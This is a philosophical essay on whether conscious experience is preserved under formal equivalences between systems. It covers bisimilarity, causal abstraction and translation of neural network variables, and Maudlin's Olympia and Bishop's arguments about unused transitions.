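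A target with open choices is harder to match. Suppose the target is the settled drinks machine, and the simulator draws a random number to choose the drink 2,000 hidden steps after it takes the coin. Until the draw, the simulator could serve either drink, whereas the target is committed to one as soon as it takes the coin. The two are therefore not even weakly bisimilar, although a user who waits through the hidden steps would receive the same offers from both. Drawing the number before taking the coin also fails, because the target has not yet chosen at that point. The simulator has to draw the number in the same step as it takes the coin.

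A similar problem arises in programming. *Recharting the Weak Silent-Step Spectrum*, a chapter of Bisping's thesis, describes a program that computes a value, A or B, then prints a heading and then the value. A compiler can speed it up by making it print the heading during the computation. The new program prints the same things in the same order, but it can print the heading while A and B are both still possible, so it isn't weakly bisimilar to the original. Bisping discusses looser relations that still hold between the two programs. One of them, contrasimilarity, allows one system to commit earlier than the other, provided the other can catch up through hidden steps. Contrasimilarity also relates the simulator with the late draw to the settled machine.

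Weak and branching bisimilarity ignore the possibility that a simulator will stay in a hidden loop forever, as long as it could leave the loop at any point. Other relations are stricter about hidden steps. Luttik and Trcka study a version of branching bisimilarity that takes endless hidden activity into account, and identify it as the finest relation in the spectrum for systems with hidden steps. Bergstra, Ponse and van der Zwaag (2003), in *Branching time and orthogonal bisimulation equivalence*, propose a relation under which hidden steps can usually be compressed but not removed. Under that relation, a simulator with eight hidden steps per input could match one with 5,000, but neither could match a target that has none.

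None of these relations measures speed, which can matter to whatever the system interacts with. Reghem (2024), in *Branching Bisimilarity for Processes with Time-outs*, considers systems that immediately take any available hidden step or any visible step their surroundings allow, and time out only when they have neither. If such a system were waiting for a simulator's reply, and the simulator took enough hidden steps first, the system could time out just as it would if no reply came.

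### The relations as functionalist commitments

Known algorithms can check which of these relations hold between two finite machines. Bisping and Jansen (2024), in *One Energy Game for the Spectrum*, give a single procedure that decides a wide range of them at once, from a form of branching bisimilarity to weak trace equivalence. Van Glabbeek holds that process theory should not look for one true relation among them, because which aspects of behavior matter depends on a system's environment and its user's interests. A functionalist about experience can't take this view, since whether someone has a headache does not depend on anyone else's interests.

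*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) uses bisimulation and similar relations to study how closely the brain's model of its environment must match the environment. It argues that the two can produce the same observations over time without having the same structure. It doesn't address when two systems have the same experience.

We can nevertheless read each relation as a possible functionalist commitment, namely that experience is invariant under it. The coarser the relation, the more it excludes from what experience could depend on:

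| If experience is invariant under | It cannot depend on |
|---|---|
| Trace equivalence | Anything except which histories are possible |
| Failure equivalence | When a choice is made, if no pattern of offers and refusals could reveal it |
| Weak bisimilarity | Options that disappear during hidden steps, if a visible step could also have removed them |
| Branching bisimilarity | How many hidden steps occur while the available options stay the same |
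| Bisimilarity that counts hidden steps | Redundant states, or which parts carry the states |

Trace equivalence amounts to behaviorism about possible histories. It is cruder than the view that a mind is a set of dispositions, because it leaves out what a system would refuse. Suppose one café customer is undecided and will take tea or coffee, whichever the waiter has. Another decides on sitting down, sometimes for tea and sometimes for coffee, and then refuses the alternative. Both can place the same orders, but being undecided plausibly feels different from having decided. If so, experience isn't invariant under trace equivalence. Failure equivalence distinguishes the two customers, so a behaviorist who cares about dispositions can also accept that their experiences differ.

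It is much harder to find a difference in experience between the early and late lever machines. Suppose two people must each name a drink ten seconds from now. In one, an undetectable process has already fixed the answer. In the other, nothing fixes it until the person speaks. Both would have the same possible answers to any question asked during the ten seconds, since a difference would appear in their traces. So if one could report a feeling of openness, the other could too. Copying each person and questioning the copies could reveal that one answer was already fixed, but that is no reason to think it felt fixed.

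A better argument for bisimilarity doesn't require a special feeling of openness. Experience occurs at particular times, and Chalmers's principle compares systems in matching states. The open and settled machines start out trace equivalent, but after the coin the open machine is in a state not trace equivalent to either state of the settled machine. A trace functionalist who said that the two had the same experience before the coin would have no matching states to compare after it. Failure and simulation equivalence can have the same problem. When two machines are in bisimilar states, every step by one has a matching step by the other that leads to bisimilar states. Any equivalence that guarantees matching steps to equivalent states is itself a bisimulation, so bisimilarity is the coarsest equivalence that does.

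A trace functionalist could attribute experience to whole histories rather than to moments. Two machines that both take a coin and serve tea would then be compared by that shared history. This is a strange view of a headache, which hurts before the history is complete.

The argument from moments favors branching bisimilarity over weak bisimilarity when applied to hidden steps. A person corresponding to the machine that always offers coffee before it can switch silently to tea would briefly waver before deciding. If wavering feels like something, two systems can be weakly bisimilar even though only one of them has to go through that moment. Branching bisimilarity distinguishes these systems, and ignores only hidden steps that leave the options unchanged.

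This relation may still ignore too much, because it pairs 5,000 successive states of the simulator with one state of the target. Anyone who thinks experience is invariant under it must hold that the simulator's experience stays the same throughout those steps, and that the extra time does not make the experience seem longer. A functionalist can reasonably accept this, because the simulator never reports a longer duration than the target would. But someone who thinks each physical step contributes to experience will want a relation that counts hidden steps, or at least records their presence.

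In the conclusion to *Branching Time and Abstraction*, van Glabbeek and Weijland recommend branching bisimilarity when people have not settled what is observable. Systems that match under a fine relation also match under the coarser ones, so the match still holds if people later decide to observe less. This advice is also useful for thinking about experience. If a simulator is branching bisimilar to a brain, everyone who accepts that relation or a coarser one as the standard for having the same experience should agree that the simulator has the brain's experience. A simulator that fails the test could still have the same experience.

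### What every level leaves out

The two tollbooths have matching states and transitions, as do the wheel and the relay register, so no relation in the spectrum can distinguish either pair. The states of a process have no inner parts, only transitions to other states, and van Glabbeek remarks that there is almost never a reason to distinguish processes whose diagrams are isomorphic. Chalmers and proponents of integrated information theory do have a reason, because they care about which parts carry the states.

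The omission affects independence as well as the encoding of states. Suppose one machine has two lamps, each with its own switch that works once, and another has a single controller that lights the same two lamps in either order. Each machine has four states (neither lamp lit, only the first, only the second, or both), and the transitions are the same. But the lamps are independent only in the first machine, because in the second both depend on the controller.

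Van Glabbeek treats such causal dependence between actions as a separate dimension of comparison. *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* (2026) notes that "truly concurrent" equivalences, which are sensitive to this dependence, fall outside his spectrum. These equivalences could distinguish the two lamp machines but probably not the tollbooths, because a tollbooth's only input is a coin, and in both circuits the effect of each coin depends on the coins before it.

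## Causal abstraction and sameness under intervention

Process equivalences don't depend on which part of a system does what. We can find that out by changing one part and seeing what follows. In the machine with two lamps and two switches, jamming one switch leaves the other lamp working. In the machine with a single controller, jamming the controller disables both lamps. Flipping one flip-flop distinguishes the two tollbooths in much the same way. A functionalist could therefore say that two systems have the same organization if they respond alike to the same interventions. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same intervention when the parts of the two systems don't correspond.

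### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable. The mechanism is a rule that fixes the variable's value given the values of other variables.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a circuit for a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and must judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the pairs are two diamonds and two smiling faces, or two different shapes and two different faces. The answer is no if they are two different shapes and two identical faces.

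| Variable | Rule | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Inputs, 0 or 1 | The two shapes |
| A3, A4 | Inputs, 0 or 1 | The two faces |
| B1 | 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0 | Whether the shapes match |
| B2 | 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0 | Whether the faces match |
| C | 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0 | The answer |

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, replacing that variable's mechanism with a constant and leaving every other mechanism alone. On inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs match, so B1, B2 and C are all 1. If we hold B2 at 0, it no longer depends on the inputs, and C becomes 0 while the inputs and B1 stay as they were.

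Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata (CSAs) fit this format, with the components as variables.

### When one model abstracts another

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when a detailed model L and a simpler model H both describe the same system correctly. Their answer uses two maps. The map τ sends each setting of L's variables to a setting of H's variables, and the map ω sends each allowed intervention on L to an intervention on H. The simpler model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

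τ(the outcome of L under i) = the outcome of H under ω(i).

This is the homomorphism equation with interventions in place of time steps. The map ω must also reach every allowed intervention on H and preserve order. If one intervention on L extends another by fixing further variables, the corresponding interventions on H must be related in the same way. Rubenstein and colleagues show that if ω didn't preserve order, leaving L alone could correspond to intervening on H.

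Their example of a failure is total cholesterol. Blood contains two kinds, LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite effects on the heart. A model that includes only the total cannot predict either diet's effect.

Beckers and Halpern (*Abstracting Causal Models*, 2018) object that exact transformation is too permissive, partly because the modeler chooses which interventions to allow and how to match them. In one of their examples, 99 voters in three groups respond to two advertisements, and the simpler model records only each group's total and the winner. The match is exact if we may intervene only on the advertisements, but it is unclear what intervention on the simpler model would correspond to changing one person's vote.

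Beckers and Halpern therefore propose a series of stricter definitions, ending with constructive abstraction. This divides the variables of L into clusters, one for each variable of H, possibly leaving some variables out. The value of each variable in H must depend only on its own cluster, and every intervention on H must have a counterpart that acts on the corresponding clusters. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats constructive abstraction as perhaps the paradigm of causal abstraction. Beckers and Halpern also define strong abstraction, which considers all potential interventions but does not require clusters. They conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes some that are not.

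Geiger and colleagues give an example in which a small neural network abstracts to the matching circuit. The cluster for B1 has two hidden units. One measures how far the first input exceeds the second, and the other how far the second exceeds the first, with negative results counted as zero. Both units are zero exactly when the inputs match, so B1 is 1 when the two units are equal. The abstraction omits a later row of units, which has no counterpart in the circuit.

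Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that every such alignment combines three operations: forgetting variables (such as the idle third bit of the longer shift register), merging several variables into one (such as treating a minicolumn as one unit), and merging several values of one variable (such as ignoring a relay's exact temperature). Constructive abstraction is thus a part-by-part version of homomorphism. If it forgets and merges nothing, it reduces to component-wise isomorphism.

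Like homomorphism, causal abstraction can hold in one direction without holding in the other, so it is not by itself a relation of sameness. The definition is also all-or-nothing, although *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends it to near matches.

### Changing the variables

Unlike abstraction, translation keeps all the detail but divides it into different variables. A translation is a one-to-one map between the settings of two lists of variables, together with the mechanisms that result. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a circuit that computes whether two inputs are both 1. It stores the inputs as two numbers rotated by 20 degrees, so each stored number mixes both inputs, and the last step undoes the rotation. If we rotate our variables by the same angle, each new variable holds exactly one input.

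Translation is symmetric, unlike abstraction, because the reverse of a translation is also a translation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements a computation if we can translate the system's variables and then obtain the computation by constructive abstraction. This account is incomplete until someone specifies which translations are admissible, a question they discuss at length but don't settle.

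There is a practical reason for allowing translations. Researchers trained a neural network on the matching task and could not find any group of its units that played the role of B1 or B2. After rotating a hidden layer's space of values, they found variables that did. Networks usually spread each piece of information over many units, so a theory that required each variable to have its own units would miss most of their structure.

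### The circuit that skips a step

Geiger and colleagues also test their account with a second circuit, which I will call the direct circuit. It has the same inputs and gives the same answers, but its middle parts are different. D1 records whether the shapes match, as B1 does. D2 computes the overall answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2. No part records whether the faces match, and nothing depends on D1.

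The direct circuit nevertheless contains enough information to work out whether the faces match:

| D1: shapes match | D2: overall answer | Faces match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we define B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 when D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise, each setting of the D variables corresponds to exactly one setting of the B variables. This translation yields the two-step circuit, so if all translations are admissible, the direct circuit implements the two-step one.

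The interventions correspond too, but matching a change to one variable in the two-step circuit can require changing two in the direct circuit. Suppose the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, so the shapes differ, the faces match and the answer is 0. Setting B1 to 1 in the two-step circuit changes the answer to 1, but setting D1 to 1 in the direct circuit leaves it at 0, because C depends only on D2. To get the same effect, we must also give D2 a new rule that checks only whether the faces match.

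Conversely, flipping D1 alone in the direct circuit corresponds to flipping both B1 and B2 in the other circuit. This leaves C unchanged, because C depends only on whether B1 and B2 are equal.

Geiger and colleagues accept the direct circuit as an implementation in a minimal sense. The translation determines what would happen if someone changed any variable of the two-step circuit. The operations are also modular, so someone can perform two of them in either order without one disturbing the other. They acknowledge that many people will feel that the direct circuit does not really run the two-step algorithm, and they attribute this feeling to standards of good explanation. If a child judges shapes and faces by the two-step method, we can predict success with a new pair of arrows, provided that the child can feed the arrows into the same comparison. We cannot make such predictions from a strained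 translation.

This explains why scientists might prefer one description, but it cannot settle a question about experience, because experience does not depend on what anyone wants to predict. The relevant difference is in how the parts affect each other. In the two-step circuit, a state records whether the faces match, and the match affects the answer through that state. The direct circuit has no such state. D1 and D2 together determine whether the faces match, but no gate receives both. To report whether the faces match, the direct circuit would need an extra gate to compare D1 with D2.

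The same difference could exist in a system complex enough to have experience. Suppose we define noticing a match, in functionalist terms, as being in a state that matching faces cause and that affects a judgment. The two-step system would then notice that the faces match and the direct system would not, although the two are translations of each other. Chalmers's account also distinguishes them, because it requires each component to occupy its own physical region, and here D1 would have to carry B1 and part of B2.

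Geiger and colleagues describe their account as capturing the spirit of Chalmers's view, but unrestricted translation removes the feature that led him to prefer CSAs. The wheel and the relay register are translations of each other, because each of the wheel's four positions corresponds to one pattern of the two relays. The two tollbooths are also translations of each other. Setting the third bit of the ripple counter to 1 from state A changes one flip-flop, while the corresponding change in the feedback circuit changes all three, from 000 to 111. The corresponding change in the feedback circuit from B or C changes two flip-flops, and from D only one. If all translations preserve experience, then so does every global isomorphism, and the arrangement of parts does not matter.

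### The exclusive-or machine in three forms

Kanai and Ma take the opposite approach and restrict the interventions that count. Their example is a machine with two bits, x and y. At each tick, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes the exclusive-or (XOR) of the old x and the input u, meaning 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal:

x′ = y, y′ = x XOR u.

The output is x. The output two ticks later is the present output, flipped if the present input is 1. The machine therefore keeps two parity counts, one for inputs on even ticks and one for inputs on odd ticks, and outputs them alternately.

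Kanai and Ma consider three ways to build it. The recurrent version has one register for x and one for y, and overwrites both at every tick. The unfolded version has separate nodes x0, y0, x1, y1 and so on, each of which the circuit computes once. The third version is a table that lists the output for every input history. If the unfolded version has enough nodes, all three give the same outputs, so the ordinary quotient does not distinguish them.

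Interventions on y show more of the structure. In this example, every input is 0 and the machine starts with both bits at 0. Each cell gives x and then y:

| Tick | No intervention | Set y to 1 at tick 1 only | Hold y at 1 from tick 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Clamping one register produces the last column in the recurrent machine, but producing it in the unfolded machine requires setting y1, y2, y3 and y4 separately.

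Kanai and Ma use this difference to define when two states are equivalent. An intervention or readout is admissible if it belongs to the system's own physical organization and not to an observer's interpretation of it. Two states are equivalent if every admissible readout would give the same sequence of values from both, whatever admissible interventions and inputs follow. Merging equivalent states gives the mechanism-enriched quotient. The ordinary quotient is the special case in which the only readout is the output and the only interventions are inputs.

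Kanai and Ma also define a relation between systems called intrinsic causal-computational realization. One system realizes another if their physical states can be grouped in ways that pass Kanai and Ma's tests for belonging to the system itself, and if there are one-to-one correspondences between their states, inputs, interventions and readouts. The two systems must respond alike under these correspondences. The realizing system must be physically real and include any body or environment that belongs to the relevant organization. If a conscious property depends only on this structure, any system that realizes a conscious system with that property also has it. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions. The substantive claims are that experience depends on this structure and that the definition describes it correctly.

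Under this definition, a machine with two registers realizes the target. The unfolded version does not, because no single node plays the role of y over time, so clamping one register does not correspond to any intervention on a single node. The definition also distinguishes the tollbooths from each other if each admissible intervention sets a single flip-flop.

According to Kanai and Ma, the table fails because nothing in it corresponds to setting x or reading y unless its physical organization supplies such a component. This is not clear, because a complete table with a pointer that moves from entry to entry responds systematically to interventions on the pointer. If the first input is 0, the pointer moves to the entry for the history "0". If we then move it to the entry for "1", all later outputs will be the same as if we had set y to 1 at tick 1. If we group the entries by the values of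 x and y they stand for, we get four blocks, and the current block and the next input always determine the next block. Like the wheel, the table lacks separate parts for x and y, so it fails only if the two variables need separate carriers.

### One variable for each tick

Whether the unfolded machine counts as having the same causal organization as the recurrent one depends on how we model the recurrent one. Causal models usually avoid loops, since it is hard to say what a variable does if it is among its own causes. Geiger and colleagues mention that we can "unravel" through time a system that has loops, and Rubenstein and colleagues do this by giving each component of a recurrent process a separate variable at each moment.

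If we treat the exclusive-or machine in this way, the recurrent version has variables x0, y0, x1, y1 and so on. Its rules are that x1 copies y0 and y1 is the XOR of x0 and u0, with the same pattern at each later tick. The unfolded machine has the same variables and rules. Every intervention on any set of variables therefore has the same effect in both models, so the models are isomorphic part by part, and no relation that depends only on the models can distinguish them.

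The comparison might seem unfair because it lists the registers at every tick but each node of the unfolded machine only once. We could list the nodes at every tick as well. For ticks 0 to 4, the unfolded machine has ten nodes for x and y, and therefore 50 variables. Ten of these hold values that the machine has just computed and will use next. The other 40 represent nodes waiting for a value or storing an old one, and they affect nothing the machine computes later. Constructive abstraction allows us to drop them, which leaves the model of the recurrent machine.

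The difference Kanai and Ma find therefore depends on treating the y register at tick 1 and the y register at tick 2 as the same part. A CSA includes this information because it describes one component with one rule that applies at every tick, while a model with one variable per tick omits it.

The choice of allowed interventions can likewise create a difference between the two machines. In their theorem about recurrent processes, Rubenstein and colleagues allow only interventions that hold a component fixed at all times. Clamping y is then a single intervention, but if we allow settings at individual ticks, it is a combination of many. Both machines permit every such combination, and they differ only in which combinations count as a single intervention. Beckers and Halpern complain of the opposite problem, that a convenient choice of interventions can hide a difference between two models.

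It is not obvious why a functionalist should care whether a part persists. A machine could use several pairs of registers in rotation. With one pair, it is the recurrent machine. With two pairs, clamping one y register fixes y only on every other tick. With a pair for every tick, it is the unfolded machine. The values and the rules connecting them are the same in every case, and only the hardware that carries them changes. A functionalist who thinks a chip can take over a neuron's role needs a special reason to think experience would change if a different register took over carrying y at each tick.

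The machines do differ causally at a finer grain. Suppose we add a variable for the condition of the gate that computes y. In the recurrent machine, one gate computes y at every tick, so its condition affects y1, y2, y3 and so on. In the unfolded machine, each y node has its own gate. The two models now have different arrows, and we can explain why without a separate notion of persistence. But the conditions of the gates never change while the machines work properly, so whether they belong to the organization depends partly on how we treat faults and partly on how we treat possibilities that never occur.

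Kanai and Ma leave open whether the persistent component matters to consciousness. Their construction lets a theorist who thinks recurrence matters say exactly what the unfolded machine lacks, but it gives no reason to think the missing feature affects experience. They say their result weakens the unfolding argument, because that argument shows only that two systems match at their boundary. They are right if the correct model of the recurrent machine treats each register as one part through time. If it is enough to give each register one variable per tick, the unfolding argument applies to the inside of the machine as well.

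### Which maps are admissible

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* divides the choices involved in describing a system into three tiers:

- Labels are names for states. Someone can read one sequence of voltages as a symphony or as stock prices without changing anything about the circuit.
- A partition fixes the boundary of the system, the variables and the possible interventions. These choices depend on theory, but they can be wrong, because a bad partition predicts effects that interventions then fail to produce.
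- The grain is the level of detail at which the relevant organization exists. Once the partition is fixed, the system's own transitions determine the grain, given a criterion such as maximal integrated information.

The division is meant to answer critics who say that all computation depends on the observer. Labels do, but on this view it does not follow that the other two tiers do. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that the objectivity of the grain depends on the partition, and that they have no rule internal to the system for choosing one.

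In the exclusive-or machine, we choose a label when we call a voltage "1" and a partition when we treat a register as one variable through time. Their defense of partitions does not help with this choice of partition. Both ways of drawing the recurrent machine predict the same result for every setting of every register at every tick, so no experiment on the registers could show that either is wrong. A theory of consciousness would have to give a reason to prefer one.

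The choice matters even more for translations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, we can map any neural network to any algorithm if there are no limits on the map. In Geiger and colleagues' summary, the assumptions are roughly that the network already gives the right answers, is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and has layers that lose almost no information. The reason is easier to see when a layer's activity is different for every input. The activity then determines the input, so a complicated enough map can extract any intermediate result an algorithm would compute from that input.

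Geiger and colleagues regard this as an even stronger version of Putnam's argument about rocks, because the maps respect interventions and supply every part that the algorithm requires. They report that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding such maps in practice, but only their existence matters for organizational invariance. If experience were invariant under implementation with unrestricted maps, a network that met the conditions would have whatever experience goes with each algorithm that gives the same answers. A relation designed to capture a system's inner workings would then be hardly stricter than sameness of outputs.

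Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations. Units in neural networks respond to weighted sums, so later parts of a network can easily read information that a weighted sum can recover. But small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences stored them in a way that no linear map recovers. Geiger and colleagues expect the appropriate restrictions to vary with the kind of system and the task. That flexibility suits explaining behavior, but if experience depended on organization, there would have to be a fact about which maps preserve that organization.

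Each class of admissible maps can define its own relation of sameness, provided that the result is an equivalence relation. For circuits made of bits, three classes meet this condition and give different verdicts. The intermediate class lets us replace a bit with a sum of bits modulo 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0, as long as no information is lost:

| Admissible changes of variables | Number for three bits | Direct and two-step circuits | Two tollbooths |
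|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering and flipping bits | 48 | Different | Different |
| Also replacing bits with sums modulo 2 | 1,344 | Same | Different |
| Any one-to-one map of bit patterns | 40,320 | Same | Same |

The direct circuit passes the intermediate test because B2 is the sum of D1 and D2, flipped. The tollbooths fail because matching their states takes 000 to 000, 100 to 110 and 010 to 010. A map that preserved sums would then have to take 110 to 100, but the feedback circuit's pattern for that state is 101. Whether a map counts as linear also depends on the arithmetic we use for the bits. If we treated them as ordinary numbers, a linear map would not relate the direct circuit to the two-step one either, because ordinary sums cannot express "1 if the two are equal".

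A functionalist could try to justify a restriction by asking which quantities the system's own parts respond to. In the direct circuit, no part responds to whether the faces match, so this test would rule out the translation that introduces B2. A rotated feature in a neural network could pass, because units in the next layer can respond to it by weighting their inputs. The test's advantage is that it depends on the system rather than on anyone's explanatory aims. But what a part responds to depends on what it would do in other circumstances, including some that may never arise.

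## Whether unused transitions count

Every exact comparison so far, from global isomorphism to causal abstraction, depends partly on what systems would do in circumstances that never arise. Suppose the two-bit shift register starts in state A and receives only zeros. It stays in A and uses only one of its eight transitions. If a fault made the other seven lead to wrong states and wrong outputs, the run would be the same, yet the faulty register would no longer have the same organization as a working one. A headache happens at a particular time, while most of a brain's possible transitions never happen, so it is not obvious why the headache should depend on them.

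### Why a rock does not run every automaton

The usual reason for including unused transitions is that organization is too easy to find without them, as Hilary Putnam's argument about rocks shows. Chalmers presents a version for automata without inputs, which matches a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07, to an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock's exact physical condition never repeats, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it. We call every condition the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "a", and every condition in the other minutes "b". The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's sequence. The same method works for any other sequence, so if running the right automaton were enough for a mind, the rock would have one.

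Chalmers objects that the rock's change from a to b is unreliable, since slightly different weather might have put it into a condition that counts as neither. He also objects that Putnam's recipe matches the rock only to a trace, the list of states in a single run, and so ignores transitions that the run does not use. If the automaton has a transition from C to D but never enters C during the run, the recipe assigns no condition of the rock to C. If we pick one arbitrarily, nothing ensures that it would lead to a condition assigned to D.

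Putnam objected that counterfactuals rest on a vague idea of which possible situations are most similar to the actual one. Chalmers answers that his conditionals need no measure of similarity, because they cover every situation in which the system is in the given state, however it got there, perhaps excluding extraordinary circumstances.

A rock can implement an automaton without inputs even if we require the unused transitions to hold. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably moves through a series of distinct states, and a dial that stays as someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we let successive clock states stand for the automaton's run from its starting state. If that run misses some states, we let the clock states with the dial at 2 stand for a run from one of the missing states, and so on until every state is covered. Every transition then holds reliably, including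 the unused ones. Chalmers thinks most physical systems contain a clock and a dial, and concludes that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind.

With inputs, one state can lead to several others. The clock in the rock would advance in the same way whatever the input, so it would not satisfy the transition table of an automaton that responds to input. A wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life could also go through the right sequence of states, but Chalmers holds that a system capable of cognition must be able to go through different ones. He applies this even to a person who is blind, deaf and paralyzed, whose visual cortex would still respond if something stimulated it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* similarly argues that a single trajectory fits many computations, while a real mechanism has an organized space of possible trajectories.

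These arguments show that we need unused transitions to say which automaton a system runs, but not that experience depends on which automaton it runs. The best-known argument against computational theories of consciousness relies on the difference between these two claims.

### Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, asks how little physical activity a machine needs in order to run a program. He argues that three claims cannot all be true:

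- Sufficiency: for any conscious experience, there is a program and some starting data such that any machine running the program on those data has the experience while it runs.
- Necessity: a system has the experience only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.
- Supervenience: two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experience, if any, during that period.

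Experiences happen at particular times, which supports the third claim. Someone can have a toothache at 12:05, for example, and stimulating the brain at a given time can produce a pain at that time. Putting an inert object nearby, with no causal contact, should not affect the toothache.

Maudlin begins with any machine that runs the program. He calls it Klara and imagines it as clockwork. Klara's memory is a series of water troughs, each storing 1 if full and 0 if empty. He takes one run and rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them. Where Klara returns to an earlier trough, he adds a second one joined to it by a pipe. All the work on the troughs during that run then consists of moving along a row, filling some and emptying others.

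A simple arm can do this with a hose and some rods that open drains. But the arm would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't computing anything of interest. By the necessity claim, it has no experience.

Maudlin then restores the missing alternatives by adding a float and a copy of Klara to each trough. A latch holds the float at the height the water will have in the recorded run, and a wooden block freezes the copy in the state Klara would be in at that point. The arm releases the latch as it passes. If the water is at the expected height, the float stays still. Otherwise, the float moves and pulls a chain that removes the block, the copy takes over the computation, and another chain stops the arm.

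Olympia consists of the arm, the floats and the frozen copies of Klara. Maudlin defines Olympia as being in a given state if a running copy of Klara is in that state, or if the arm is at a trough where Klara would have been in that state. Under this definition Olympia satisfies the program's whole table, so it runs the program.

When Olympia runs on the recorded data, the arm moves along the row and releases the floats, which do not move, and all the copies of Klara stand still. The sufficiency claim implies that Olympia has the toothache. Since the copies add no activity, the supervenience claim implies that the arm would have it without them, but the necessity claim implies that it would not. Maudlin concludes that there cannot be a computational theory of consciousness, because a theory that gave up sufficiency or necessity would no longer explain experience by computation, and supervenience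 seems too plausible to abandon.

Two variations make supervenience harder to reject. In the first, someone hangs a thin metal plate between the frozen gears of each copy, where it touches nothing. If a block came out, the gears would now jam against the plate, so the unused transitions would fail. If those transitions count, the toothache should stop, although the plates never affect anything. In the second, the chains rust over many runs until they would break if pulled. The toothache should vanish at the run when they become too weak, although nothing else distinguishes that run.

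Maudlin argues that a system's physical activity can stay the same when what it would do in other circumstances changes. If we remove pins that the ball never touches from a pinball machine, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, even though some other pushes would now send it somewhere different. He also imagines a perfect recording that shows the same neurons firing in the same pattern during two periods. Between them, a synapse that played no part in either period was cut. Researchers would infer that the person had the same experience twice, but a computationalist has to allow that the person may have been unconscious the second time.

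The argument is strong against anyone who thinks experience depends on present activity alone, but weaker against those who doubt this, as Chalmers does. In his paper on rocks, he says that Maudlin's question needs a full treatment, but points out that such conditionals are part of what computational organization is. Elsewhere he adds that it is hard to see how any physical property gives rise to experience, so it isn't much harder to accept that some of the relevant properties are dispositions. This answers the general worry about dispositions but does little to make the metal plates seem relevant.

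### Deleting the alternatives one at a time

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, reaches a similar conclusion gradually. He begins with Turing's example of a wheel that clicks between three positions unless someone applies a brake. If we don't know whether the brake will be applied, each position has two possible successors. Once we know that the brake stays off, the wheel can only follow one cycle. Fixing the input removes the branches from any such machine, and Putnam's recipe works for machines without branches.

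Bishop then imagines a robot, R1, with the fine-grained organization of a conscious being. It looks at a red square throughout, and we know its whole input in advance. At each branch point in its program, we delete a transition that the run never uses. The result, R2, can go through only one sequence of states. If R1 sees red vividly and R2 sees nothing, the experience must change at some deletion. But each robot differs from the one before it only in lacking a sequence of states that neither would have entered. Bishop finds it implausible that this could matter, and infers that R1 and R2 have the same experience. By Putnam's recipe, any open physical system would then have that experience too, which Bishop takes to refute functionalism.

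Chalmers objects that the deletions gradually destroy the robot's cognitive states, such as its beliefs, by making it less able to respond. Replacing neurons with equivalent chips avoids this problem because the chips preserve those states. Bishop replies that sensitivity to input cannot matter in itself. Suppose a fault in R1 leaves the image of a red square in its camera's memory whatever is in front of it. R1 would always report red, but its program would read the same numbers and run as it does when a red square is really there, so its experience should be the same. Chalmers answers that R1 with the faulty camera is like a blind person, whose inner processes could still have gone differently, while R2 is like a humanoid programmed to go through one series of brain states.

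Chalmers seems right about the camera, because freezing it leaves the dependence between parts intact, while Bishop's deletions eventually remove all of it. The shift register illustrates how a deletion can do this. When the register receives only zeros, the second bit copies a 0 from the first at every tick, and the rule's entry for copying a 1 is never used. If we delete that entry, the second bit becomes 0 whatever the first bit holds, so it no longer depends on the first.

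This also distinguishes Bishop's robot from Olympia. The bit now working in the register carries the alternative itself, whereas Olympia's alternatives depend on separate machines that do nothing.

### Counting only the parts that are working

Several replies to Maudlin rely on this difference. Eric Barnes argued in 1991 that a machine computes during a run only if its states and data actually bring about its next states. On his account, Olympia isn't computing during the recorded run, even though it has all the right dispositions, because the water in the troughs does not bring about the arm's movements. Barnes thus rejects the sufficiency claim in Maudlin's form, because he thinks satisfying the whole table is not enough.

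Klein's *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* traces the difficulty to the idea that consciousness depends on activity while computation depends on structure. He proposes that the activity of computing consists entirely of changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that implements the computation. A system then needs no extra structure, and it can implement a program running on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them. On this view, the frozen copies of Klara make no difference to whether the arm is computing.

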